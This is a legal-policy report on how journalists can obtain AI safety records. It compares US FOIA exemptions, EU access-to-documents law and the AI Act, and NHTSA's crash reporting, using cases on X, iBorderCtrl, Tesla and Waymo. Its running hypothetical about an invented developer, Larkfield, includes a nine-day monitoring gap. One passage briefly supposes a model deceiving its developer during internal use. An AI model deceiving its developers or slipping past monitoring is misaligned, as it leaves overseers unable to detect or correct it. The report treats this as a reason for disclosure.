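If Protect Democracy won on every point, the public would get seven pages of rules, a draft order and the names of the organizations that get powerful models early. People could then see whether the framework has clear criteria and whether officials have favored particular companies. The records wouldn't show whether any model is safe. Protect Democracy didn't ask for developers' risk assessments, incident reports or test results, so the judge has no reason to rule on them.

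The review program will probably generate such records. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and results from tests that try to make the models misbehave. A journalist who wants the answers will have to make a new request, and the companies will have a much stronger case for withholding them under Exemption 4 than the government has for withholding its own rules.

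The ruling on the 2015 Act could still affect those requests. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gives its six-page risk summary to officials as part of a pre-release review. The passage about where its security is weakest may well describe a vulnerability, so the Act could cover it even on a narrow reading. If the judge accepts that the Act also covers a government policy and a list of customers, officials will be tempted to apply it to the whole summary, including the account of the nine days when the monitoring software recorded nothing. They wouldn't have to show that disclosure would harm Larkfield.

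A narrow ruling would leave the journalist with the ordinary Exemption 4 argument about that gap. Another judge in the same court could still disagree with the ruling, since only an appeals court decision would bind them both. The case might also end without any ruling on the exemptions, for instance if the White House publishes the framework.

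## The EU AI Office and the right of access to documents

The documents that AI companies send to the EU's AI Office contain far more detail than the American state forms, and no EU law exempts them as a class from public access. People request them under Regulation 1049/2001, and the Commission can refuse access only for reasons listed in that regulation.

EU law has not settled whether the Commission has to read a Model Report before refusing to release it. EU courts let institutions apply a general presumption of confidentiality to some classes of documents and refuse access without examining each one. If Model Reports belong to such a class, requesters will normally get nothing. Otherwise officials will have to justify each passage they withhold.

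### What companies send and what they publish

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a Model Report on each model and a safety framework that describes how they manage the most serious risks across all their models. They must send unredacted copies unless national security law requires redactions.

The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents. The AI Act requires these reports from the provider of any model that poses "systemic risk" (the company that puts the model on the EU market), whether or not it has signed the code.

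Officials can formally ask a provider for more. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, such a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Even the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts has limited access to the answers. Under the rules in Springflod's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*, only the panel member handling the matter and named contributors can see them, for a limited time.

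The code requires companies to publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report outlines the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and the company can remove commercially sensitive information or anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. A model that is at least as safe as one already assessed may not need a summary. Neither the code nor the AI Act requires anyone to publish incident reports or answers to the AI Office's questions, so a records request may be the public's only way to see them.

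Only EU citizens, and people or organizations based in the EU, have a right to request access to documents. An American journalist based outside the EU would need a colleague in the EU to send the request. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend the deadline by another 15.

### The exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001

Article 4 of the regulation lists the exceptions, which is the EU's term for exemptions. These are the ones most likely to affect AI safety documents:

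| Exception | What it might protect in an AI file | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security, defense and international relations | Steps a model gave for making a weapon, or how a company guards its model's weights | No |
| Commercial interests | Training methods, the design of a monitoring system, unannounced products | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Evidence about a possible breach of the AI Act | Yes |
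| Unfinished decisions | A draft assessment of whether a company must do more testing | Yes, and the Commission must first show that release would seriously undermine its decision-making |

The Commission normally has to explain how releasing a particular document would harm one of these interests. The risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable. If only part of the document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. Courts give the Commission more freedom to judge threats to public security.

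Under the EU's public interest test, requesters can make an argument that isn't available under FOIA's Exemption 4. An EU court can't order the Commission to release a document, but it can annul a refusal that gave the public interest too little weight. The requester has to identify a specific public interest, beyond openness in general, and show how the document would serve it.

### Whether Article 78 overrides the right of access

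The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act binds national authorities as well as the Commission. It protects trade secrets, inspections, investigations, public security, and legal proceedings. The article doesn't mention Regulation 1049/2001, so courts will have to decide how the two laws apply together.

The AI Act's confidentiality clause, Article 78, probably doesn't override the right of access under Regulation 1049/2001. The two regulations have equal rank, and Article 78 contains no provision giving it priority. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also has a confidentiality clause, and in a dispute over that law the European Commission acknowledged that the act "does not exclude the application" of Regulation 1049/2001. It would be hard to explain why the AI Act's clause has a stronger effect.

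The wording of Article 78 supports this reading. Authorities must keep information confidential "in accordance with Union or national law", and Regulation 1049/2001 is Union law. The interests that Article 78 protects also largely match the regulation's exceptions, so an official could obey both laws by releasing whatever the exceptions don't cover.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read a similar duty narrowly. In *BaFin v. Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money in a fraud asked Germany's financial regulator for its file on the firm. The court held that the regulator's duty of professional secrecy didn't cover everything in the file. Information was confidential only if it wasn't already public and its release would probably harm the firm, someone else or the system of supervision. The court added that business secrets normally lose this protection after five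 years.

A company's lawyer would reply that Article 78 is newer and more specific than the general access law, and that it would achieve little if a records request could get around it. The article also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it, which slightly supports the company's reading. It also means that authorities may have deleted the data before someone requests it.

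Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets except in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Lawmakers wrote Article 5 to protect people sued for revealing secrets, so it probably doesn't give journalists a right to obtain them, but the exception does make it harder to argue that trade secrets always take priority.

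### How courts came to accept presumptions

Even if Article 78 leaves the right of access intact, the Commission could argue that the exceptions cover every Model Report in full. It would rely on a line of cases that began when Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, a German glassmaker, asked for files on state aid (government subsidies that the Commission reviews). The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the Commission could presume that releasing such files would undermine its investigations. The state aid rules gave file access only to the government that paid the subsidy, and a records request would have let others get around those rules.

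Courts later accepted presumptions against disclosure for merger files, cartel files, continuing proceedings against EU member states, and investigations by the EU's anti-fraud office. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the rules for each of these procedures give outsiders no access to the file and bind the Commission to confidentiality.

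When a presumption against disclosure applies, the Commission doesn't have to release even the harmless parts of a document. A requester can try to show, without seeing the document, that it falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest requires its release. The European Commission (2024) applied such a presumption to the file on an Irish program that subsidizes tree planting, a subject with few obvious secrets.

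EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, argues that presumptions of confidentiality are hard to reconcile with Regulation 1049/2001 and let the Commission keep much of its work from the public. However, the Court of Justice confirmed in cases about drug trial reports that an institution does not have to rely on a presumption and may examine the documents instead.

The European Commission (2024) then added a list of presumptions to its rules of procedure. The list covers procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for large technology companies) "and comparable administrative procedures". It doesn't name the AI Act, but officials could easily call the AI Office's procedures comparable.

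Courts don't have to accept that. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that no court had recognized a presumption for either digital law when the Commission adopted the list. The campaign group also quotes internal guidance that tells staff to refuse access to some types of file without assessing them individually, even though courts have "not (yet)" approved this. Two lawsuits against the rules, one by the environmental law group ClientEarth, were before the General Court in November 2025. In a case against the Council, the same court held that an institution can't use its own internal documents to change its duties under Regulation 1049/2001.

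### The 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines

The best new argument for a presumption comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has governed evaluations of general-purpose AI models and proceedings to fine their providers since August 10. It restricts access to case files, and similar restrictions persuaded courts to accept a presumption in the state aid and merger cases.

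Only the provider that faces a fine can see the file, and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The provider gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence but may not show it to the provider. None of them can see the Commission's internal documents. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the provider's model, that company can comment before the Commission drops the case, but it has no right to see the file.

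A journalist who could get the Commission's file through a records request might see more of it than the company facing the fine. Courts have accepted this argument for withholding files before, and they will probably accept a presumption against disclosure once the Commission has formally opened proceedings against a provider.

A requester could argue that Article 9 of the 2026 regulation forbids disclosure only "in so far as" documents contain confidential information. The Commission can also require companies to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version it can share. If that version already exists, releasing it would take little effort. But the EU's antitrust rules have similar wording, and the Court of Justice still accepted a presumption against disclosing cartel files.

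In the Digital Services Act, Parliament and the Council gave companies under investigation access to the file, but the AI Act leaves such details to the Commission. A requester could therefore argue that the Commission shouldn't be able to reduce the public's rights by writing a file-access rule for itself. This argument isn't decisive, since the Commission also wrote the detailed antitrust rules.

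The case for a presumption is much weaker for a Model Report that a company submits before a product launch. Article 8 of the 2026 regulation covers access to the file for a provider that has received preliminary findings, and Article 9 covers information obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" against a provider. A company must submit its Model Report even if no one suspects it of breaking the law. If there are no proceedings, a records request doesn't bypass any special access rules.

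The Commission could still call its review of a Model Report an investigation. In *France v. Schlyter* (2017), a case about a French plan to register nanomaterials, the Court of Justice held that the word can cover any structured procedure for gathering and analyzing facts, even when nobody suspects a breach. But it upheld a ruling that releasing the requested document wouldn't have undermined that procedure. The exception for investigations might therefore apply to a Model Report, but the Commission would have to explain what harm releasing it would do.

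If the AI Office later opens proceedings because of a Model Report's contents, it will add the report to the investigation file. Something similar happened to a risk assessment by the social media platform X.

### The dispute over X's risk report

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission a report. The Commission received X's first report on September 14, 2023, and a journalist requested it 12 days later. The Commission department that contains the AI Office refused the request in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the journalist asked the Commission to reconsider.

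In December the Commission opened an investigation into X, based partly on the report. It did not answer the journalist's second application until June 2024, and the delay gave it a new reason to refuse. The report was now part of an investigation file, and the Commission said a general presumption against disclosure covered the whole file.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found that the refusal was maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, emphasized that platforms must publish their risk reports even if they are under investigation. They can redact sensitive parts but can't expect the whole report to stay secret. X had published a redacted version of its report in November 2024, and a journalist objected that key parts were missing.

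The Commission had argued that releasing the report could deprive X of its right to redact it, and that companies would lose trust in the Commission and become less cooperative. Anjinho replied that officials can consult a company before releasing its document and must form their own view of what is sensitive. She doubted that cooperation would suffer, because platforms are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they don't.

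The Commission also said that wanting to understand a platform's risks, or to check whether it obeys the law, was a private interest. Anjinho found that the Commission should have considered whether these reasons justified disclosure. She cited the fast development of AI tools as one reason for a "growing and important public interest" in timely information about platforms' risks.

Her decision isn't binding, and the Commission had already rejected her recommendation to examine the report. Her decision is still the closest precedent for Model Reports, but the comparison only partly favors requesters. Platforms must by law publish their full risk reports with redactions, whereas AI companies publish only a summary under a voluntary code, and sometimes don't have to publish one. The Commission can therefore argue that AI companies have a better reason to expect secrecy.

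The Ombudsman's point about cooperation applies more easily. A company could withdraw from the code if its reports became public, but the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce systemic risks. Officials could also demand its documentation and fine it for a misleading answer.

### The border lie detector

A dispute over an AI lie detector shows what a requester can win when an EU body examines documents individually. Under the iBorderCtrl research project, the EU paid for and tested a system in which travelers answered questions on video while software looked for signs of deception. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and later a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Research Executive Agency for documents about how it had approved the project and what the researchers had produced, including ethical and legal assessments of the technology.

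The agency released some material and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the system's developers. Breyer sued in March 2019. In *Breyer v. European Research Executive Agency*, the EU General Court (2021) partly agreed with him. The court found that the agency had failed to decide on his request for the approval documents and couldn't keep the ethical and legal assessments completely secret, as EU Reporter's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* also reported.

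The court held that the agency couldn't withhold discussion of the ethics or legality of automated lie detection in general to protect the developers' business, because it didn't reveal anything commercial. The agency could withhold the parts about iBorderCtrl's own methods and the risks of that particular system. Breyer eventually received many documents, some redacted, and published them in September 2023, according to his *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*.

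Breyer argued that the public needed the rest to debate whether governments should develop such technology at all. The General Court recognized this interest but didn't think it outweighed the developers'. The project was at an early research stage, as ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* explains, and the rules for EU research grants already required participants to share their results. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on September 7, 2023, in a judgment summarized in De Bandt's *Breyer Case*.

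Under this distinction, someone who requests a Model Report would easily obtain general passages about how AI could help with cyberattacks, but many such discussions are already public. The valuable parts describe how one company's model behaved in tests, and they resemble the system-specific assessments that Breyer couldn't get.

His public interest argument might work better for an AI model that is already on sale. Millions of people may be using it, so the Commission couldn't say that the debate should wait until the research is finished. The court's second reason wouldn't apply either, because AI companies don't have the publication duties that come with an EU research grant. The Commission's best substitute for that reason would be the published summary.

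### Requests to the AI Office so far

No court or Ombudsman decision on a request for a Model Report appears to have been published by early December 2026. The available evidence concerns less sensitive records.

In December 2025 a researcher asked the AI Office for documents about how the code of practice was drafted, including lists of participants, comments on the drafts and records of the contractors' work. The Commission extended its deadline to January 29 and missed it. On February 10 it asked the researcher to choose 15 documents. The Commission held 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone, and 427 submissions to an earlier consultation. The researcher objected that 15 documents were too few for the study and sent a list of priorities instead. The Commission later sent three messages with 17 attachments in total.

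That request did not involve a company's confidential safety tests, so it is better evidence of delay than of secrecy. The Commission's rules let it narrow a very large request on its own if it can't agree on a smaller one with the requester, so a person who wants safety documents should ask for a few specific ones.

The department's handling of Digital Services Act files gives a better idea of how it might treat a Model Report. The journalist in the X case told the Ombudsman about two similar requests that the Commission had refused on the basis of a presumption, although it hadn't opened a formal investigation. If the Commission treats Model Reports the same way, it will refuse requests for them even when no proceedings are open, and someone will have to challenge the refusal.

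Court challenges have succeeded fairly often. According to the Commission's annual report, the General Court gave six judgments in 2025 on the Commission's handling of access requests, and five annulled its decision at least in part. As with confirmatory applications, people who go to court probably have stronger cases than the average requester. The Ombudsman closed 104 complaints about access to Commission documents that year and found maladministration in eight, including the X case.

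### Records held by national authorities

Regulation 1049/2001 doesn't apply to national governments, which also receive AI safety documents. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. Providers of general-purpose models send their incident reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

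Requests to those authorities follow national law, so the result may depend on the country. Germany's federal information law allows the release of business secrets only with the company's consent, with no public interest test. Sweden's constitution gives people a right to see official documents, subject to a detailed secrecy law. Article 78 binds authorities in both countries, but the *Baumeister* ruling suggests that they cannot treat everything in a supervision file as confidential.

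A journalist whose request the Commission has refused can't always get the document from a national authority that holds a copy. The authority must consult the Commission unless it is already clear whether the document can be released. Article 78 of the AI Act likewise requires the Commission to consult a national authority before disclosing what that authority shared in confidence. Consultation doesn't give the authority a veto. In *Sweden v. Commission* (2007), the Court of Justice held that a member state that objects to releasing its documents must base its objection on the exceptions in the EU's access-to-documents regulation.

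### Larkfield's summary in Brussels

Larkfield, the invented developer, attached its six-page internal-use risk summary to the Model Report it sent the AI Office before its summer 2027 release. The exemptions in California and New York don't apply to this copy. If the Commission hasn't opened proceedings against Larkfield, the journalist can argue that officials must read the summary and decide what they can release.

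The AI Office could withhold the last three pages, which describe the monitor, the model's computing power and the company's security weaknesses. The exception for commercial interests covers much of this material. The passage on weaknesses could also fall under the exception for public security, which applies even when there is a public interest in disclosure.

The Commission would find it harder to withhold the passage about the nine days when the monitoring software recorded nothing. Larkfield would say that disclosure could damage its reputation, but a record of the failure gives competitors nothing to copy. The Commission would have a better reason to withhold the passage if the AI Office were still asking Larkfield about the gap, because early publicity might affect the company's answers. The journalist should explain why the public needs this particular fact, for example because Larkfield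 is about to sell a model that relies on the same monitoring software. A general argument about AI risk would probably fail, as Breyer's did.

If the Commission opens proceedings before it answers the journalist's second application, it will probably refuse to release any of the summary. Under its rules, proceedings continue until nobody can challenge the final decision in court, which could take years. The journalist could then apply again, because the end of the case would count as a change of circumstances.

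Staff comments on the gap may disappear much sooner. The Commission automatically deletes emails after six months unless someone has registered them as important, and its rules don't require staff to register informal exchanges about a matter they are still considering. The journalist should therefore request these comments immediately, along with the letter that accompanied the Model Report and any formal questions the AI Office sent to Larkfield. The AI Office has to state the purpose of a formal question, so even a heavily redacted copy might confirm that officials had noticed the problem.

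If the Commission refuses again, the journalist has about two months to sue. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free but doesn't extend that deadline. In the X case, the Ombudsman took almost 20 months to close the complaint, and the Commission still didn't release the report.

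## Driverless car crash and permit records

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make automated driving technology to report crashes in which the technology was switched on. NHTSA publishes most of each report. This is probably the closest existing model for the incident reports that AI developers must file. California, New York and Illinois exempted whole incident reports from disclosure, while NHTSA told companies in advance which fields of its form they could ask to keep secret.

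Companies also send state regulators permit applications that explain how their driverless cars handle danger. Waymo went to court to keep parts of one application secret. These applications resemble the Model Reports that AI companies send to the EU's AI Office.

### Who reports, and how fast

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while a human stays fully attentive. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The order applies to many named companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm.

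A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report those systems' less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage must be included if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

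The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. An entry marked "engaged" therefore doesn't prove that the system caused the crash, or even that it was driving at the moment of impact.

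Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report a serious crash. The 2025 amendments extended this to five days, stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that led only to a tow, and added the $1,000 threshold. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The current version lasts three years from its issue in April 2025. While an earlier version was in force, NHTSA announced plans to propose a permanent rule, Mondaq reported.

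### The three fields a company can mark confidential

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation system, the narrative of what happened, and whether the car was within its "operational design domain" (the roads and conditions the company designed the system for). NHTSA wrote that it "is providing no assurance to you" that the rest of the form will be kept confidential, and cited the Supreme Court's food stamp ruling. After that warning, companies have little basis for claiming Exemption 4 for the other fields.

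To claim that part of a crash report is confidential, a company ticks a box beside the field. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the specific words it wants withheld, or its claim for the narrative is invalid. It then emails NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted. NHTSA asks for narrow claims and doesn't promise to accept them.

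These three fields are the most useful for explaining a crash. The software version would let researchers check whether an update made cars safer. The operating conditions would help them tell whether a system failed where it was supposed to work or a driver was using it in the wrong place. The narrative may be the only account of what the car did and why.

Web searches turned up no reliable count of redactions by company. One should be fairly easy to produce, because the data files are public and NHTSA's form inserts the same phrase wherever a company has claimed confidentiality. In its 2026 *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to treat details of crashes on public roads as "rarely, if ever" confidential, but accepted that some technical specifications might deserve protection.

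### What the published fields revealed

In May 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. No police statement or news report mentioned driver assistance, but Tesla had told NHTSA that the driver-assistance system was "verified engaged". Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* drew attention to that entry in the federal data.

Reporters can make this kind of match because the published entries include the month, the city and the car's model and speed. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) uses the federal entries to identify fatal crashes. The data for July 2026 showed a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes. Four were fatal, and nobody had publicly connected those four with Autopilot or FSD, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026).

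Redactions limit what outsiders can learn about crashes. In New Jersey, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla said driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. In two other fatal crashes, Teslas with the system engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. Popa (2026) found in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla had also redacted the reasons they were stopped, and that the Dutch vehicle authority's approval file for the system was sealed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two cars had the same fault. Often they can't tell which product was running either, which is presumably why the headlines say "Autopilot/FSD".

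Crash rates are also difficult to calculate because NHTSA doesn't collect the total number of miles that each company's customers drive with a system on. The mileage has to come from elsewhere, usually the company. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 driver-assistance crashes in which air bags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, far more than a year earlier. It argued that crashes had risen faster than miles driven. The count is useful, but a comparison with human drivers would also have to account for where and when people use the system.

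NHTSA found from the dates in Tesla's reports that many described crashes from several months or more earlier, and in 2025 it opened an inquiry into the delays. In its opening letter, NHTSA called crash reports critical to the public's ability to get safety information and to its own search for defects. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a submission in the inquiry confidential, saying it would reveal how the company identifies and investigates incidents. A requester who wants to know why the reports were late would need some of that information.

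### The Washington Post's lawsuit

Suing for the data behind a regulator's finding had already proved useful. In 2017 NHTSA reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature. Randy Whitfield, a safety consultant, asked for the data behind that finding and sued when NHTSA refused. In 2018 a federal judge was not persuaded by the agency's reasons for withholding it. After getting the data, Whitfield concluded that NHTSA had used only a limited part of it and that the full set pointed to a higher crash rate after installation, according to the trade publication ISHN.

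The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for crash information the agency had redacted, and Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of Tesla's technology worked and perhaps work out how many crashes involved each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Drive quoted Tesla's warning of "financial and economic harm".

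This argument is a problem for the public because a safety researcher would do the same calculation as a rival, with the same numbers. A buyer deciding whether to trust a new version would also want the result, but Exemption 4 has no public interest test.

The judge ruled on March 25, 2026, and gave each side part of what it wanted, as summarized in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026):

| Information NHTSA withheld | Ground | Result in March 2026 |
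|---|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's crash narratives | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether a Tesla was within its operating conditions | Exemption 4 | Harm from release still in dispute |
| Information from other manufacturers | Exemption 4 | NHTSA hadn't justified withholding it |
| Exact crash locations | Exemption 6 (personal privacy) | Undecided; the judge wanted more information |

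NHTSA failed to justify withholding the other manufacturers' records because it relied on their requests for secrecy and its own decisions to grant them. The judge wanted evidence of how each company actually treated its information, and the industry's general habits weren't enough. Tesla had provided that evidence for its own records. If a company doesn't join a lawsuit over its records, the agency may therefore be unable to defend withholding them on its own.

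The Post pointed out that Tesla drivers can see some of their own car's data on a phone or touchscreen, but the judge didn't think this made the collected data public. The judge was more receptive to the Post's case on crash locations. The spreadsheets don't name anyone, and the judge thought the privacy interest looked very small so far.

The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for confidential treatment, and held that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. NHTSA never promised in its order to accept such claims, but by accepting them year after year it strengthened Tesla's case for secrecy. A new AI regulator that approves its first few redactions without much scrutiny, perhaps because it is short of staff, could strengthen companies' later claims in the same way.

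Part of the legal test doesn't fit mandatory reporting well. The judge described the required harm as damage to a company's business that discourages others from giving the government similar information. Carmakers can't lawfully stop reporting, so the more realistic fear is that they would write shorter, vaguer narratives. That would still be a loss, though NHTSA can fine companies that don't report fully.

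Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) also describes the result as partial. After the decision, NHTSA and the Post were still arguing over operating conditions, other manufacturers' information and crash locations.

### Tesla publishes its robotaxi narratives

In May 2026, two months after the ruling, Tesla dropped its confidentiality claims for a different set of narratives. It filed new versions of its reports on all 17 crashes of its robotaxis in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. Each involved a Model Y with a safety monitor in the car, according to Electrek, which had repeatedly criticized the redactions.

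The new text revealed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. Readers could not have learned this from the other published fields. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Neither crash involved a car with passengers on board. Later reports disclosed more about remote driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous &amp; Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a crash that Tesla had formally classified as a remote-operator collision.

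Tesla seems to have protected its reputation more than its technology by claiming secrecy for the narrative of the fence crash. It is hard to see what a competitor could copy from the narrative, but it affects how people interpret the crash record. A remote operator's mistake is different from a software failure, and a robotaxi that needs remote drivers is less independent than it looks.

Other narratives may contain more technical detail. Tesla also filed new versions instead of unsealing the old ones, and it may have changed the wording. A researcher could now request the original reports and compare them with the new ones. Tesla would struggle to argue that any facts it has since published are confidential.

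Tesla's decision could also indirectly affect the Post's case, because the company can no longer say that it customarily keeps all its crash narratives private. Tesla would answer that driver assistance is a separate product with different customers and software. It was still redacting driver-assistance crash narratives in the fall of 2026.

### Waymo's suit over its California permit

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in early 2021 for a permit to deploy driverless cars. In October an unidentified person requested the application, its attachments and Waymo's answers to the DMV's follow-up questions. The DMV let Waymo redact the file before releasing it. GovTech reported that the redactions removed some of the DMV's own questions entirely.

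After the requester objected, Waymo agreed on January 20, 2022, to release only some of what it had removed. The DMV said it would release the whole file unless a court ordered it not to, and Waymo sued, according to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause re* (2022). Waymo's suit was the state equivalent of a reverse-FOIA suit.

Waymo claimed trade secret protection for its cars' methods for basic driving tasks, the way the cars interact with its support staff, and internal business processes it had developed over years. The material included its emergency procedures, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. A competitor might well benefit from reading these, and a police officer or a pedestrian might also want to know what a driverless car does in an emergency.

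The DMV told the court on February 14 that it didn't oppose Waymo's request. The department had invited the company to sue, as Kennedy recounts in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology. It probably left the argument to Waymo for two reasons. California's trade secret privilege belongs to the owner of the secret, who knows far better than the DMV what competitors could use. An agency that wrongly withholds a record may also have to pay the requester's legal fees, so letting the company go to court is cheaper.

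The requester never appeared, so nobody argued for disclosure. On February 22, 2022, the court granted a preliminary injunction barring release while the case was pending. Waymo had filed detailed declarations, and the judge had no evidence of fraud or injustice, either of which can defeat the privilege. The judge also saw no sign that anyone urgently needed the information. The requester's absence appears to have been a key factor, according to the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022).

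The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that safety procedures are trade secrets. A journalist who joined such a suit could argue that hiding a known danger would "work injustice", in the words of the privilege, and could explain why the public needs the information soon. But joining takes a lawyer and money, and people who request records anonymously have a reason to stay out of court, since joining could reveal who they are.

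The same thing could happen to a request to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts an AI developer's incident reports, so the developer wouldn't need to sue to keep those private. But it might sue to block the release of correspondence or another record outside the exemption, and Cal OES, like the DMV, might decide not to take sides.

### Austin's robotaxi records

In Texas, a city that wants to withhold a record generally has to ask the state attorney general for a ruling, and a company whose information is at stake can send its own objections. A state lawyer therefore considers the question before anyone has to sue.

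Reuters reported in June 2025 that it had asked the city of Austin for its communications with Tesla, which was about to start its robotaxi service there. The city referred the request to the attorney general, and Tesla objected that release would reveal confidential information about its plans. Web searches found no record of how the attorney general ruled. Even if the city had to release everything, the messages would mainly show what Tesla told local officials before the launch. The public learned about the later crashes from Tesla's reports to the federal government.

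### Where the comparison with AI fails

A car crash usually leaves evidence that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as the damaged vehicle, witnesses, a police report or a local news story. If Tesla redacts its narrative of the crash, a reporter can still visit the scene or interview a victim's family. When an AI model deceives its developer during internal use, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, and outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate.

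Outside evidence also corrects failures in reporting. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month after the crash, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports cites these crashes to argue that a company's duty to report shouldn't depend on whether it receives notice. SB 53 has the same weakness because its reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and AI developers can't rely on outsiders to alert them to internal incidents they miss.

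One company reported 236 crashes in one month, which lets researchers look for patterns even when every narrative is blank, and a single entry reveals little about the company as a whole. An AI agency that receives only a few incident reports a year has a better reason than NHTSA to withhold even the basic fields, because they could identify the developer. Statistics are also less useful with so few reports, which makes the narratives more important.

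It is also easier to tell whether an air bag went off than whether a model's deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment that the company decides first. Two developers could therefore have the same incident and only one might report it. Some AI incident narratives would also be dangerous to publish, for example if they explained how to get around a safeguard, while few crash reports carry that kind of risk.

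NHTSA's approach could still work for some AI records. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, had to report the nine days when its monitoring software recorded nothing. A form like NHTSA's could have fields that are always public for the length of the gap, the model's name and whether the company was using the model internally. Larkfield could ask to redact particular sentences about how the monitor works. The journalist would learn about the gap without making a records request.

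Under NHTSA's actual rules, however, Larkfield wouldn't have to report the gap, because a monitoring failure that hurt nobody is more like a brake failure that causes no crash. The agency can investigate dangerous events that don't end in a crash, but the order requires reports only when a vehicle hits something or contributes to another vehicle's crash.

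## Clinical trial reports in Europe and the United States

Drug companies send regulators detailed safety evidence before they sell a product, much as AI companies send Model Reports to the EU's AI Office. The main document is the clinical study report, which describes how the company ran a trial, what happened to the patients and how the company analyzed the results. It can be thousands of pages long.

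The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often hold drug companies' reports on the same trials. EMA now publishes many of these reports. The FDA publishes its own reviews of a drug, but people who want the company's reports usually have to request them.

### How EMA gave up secrecy

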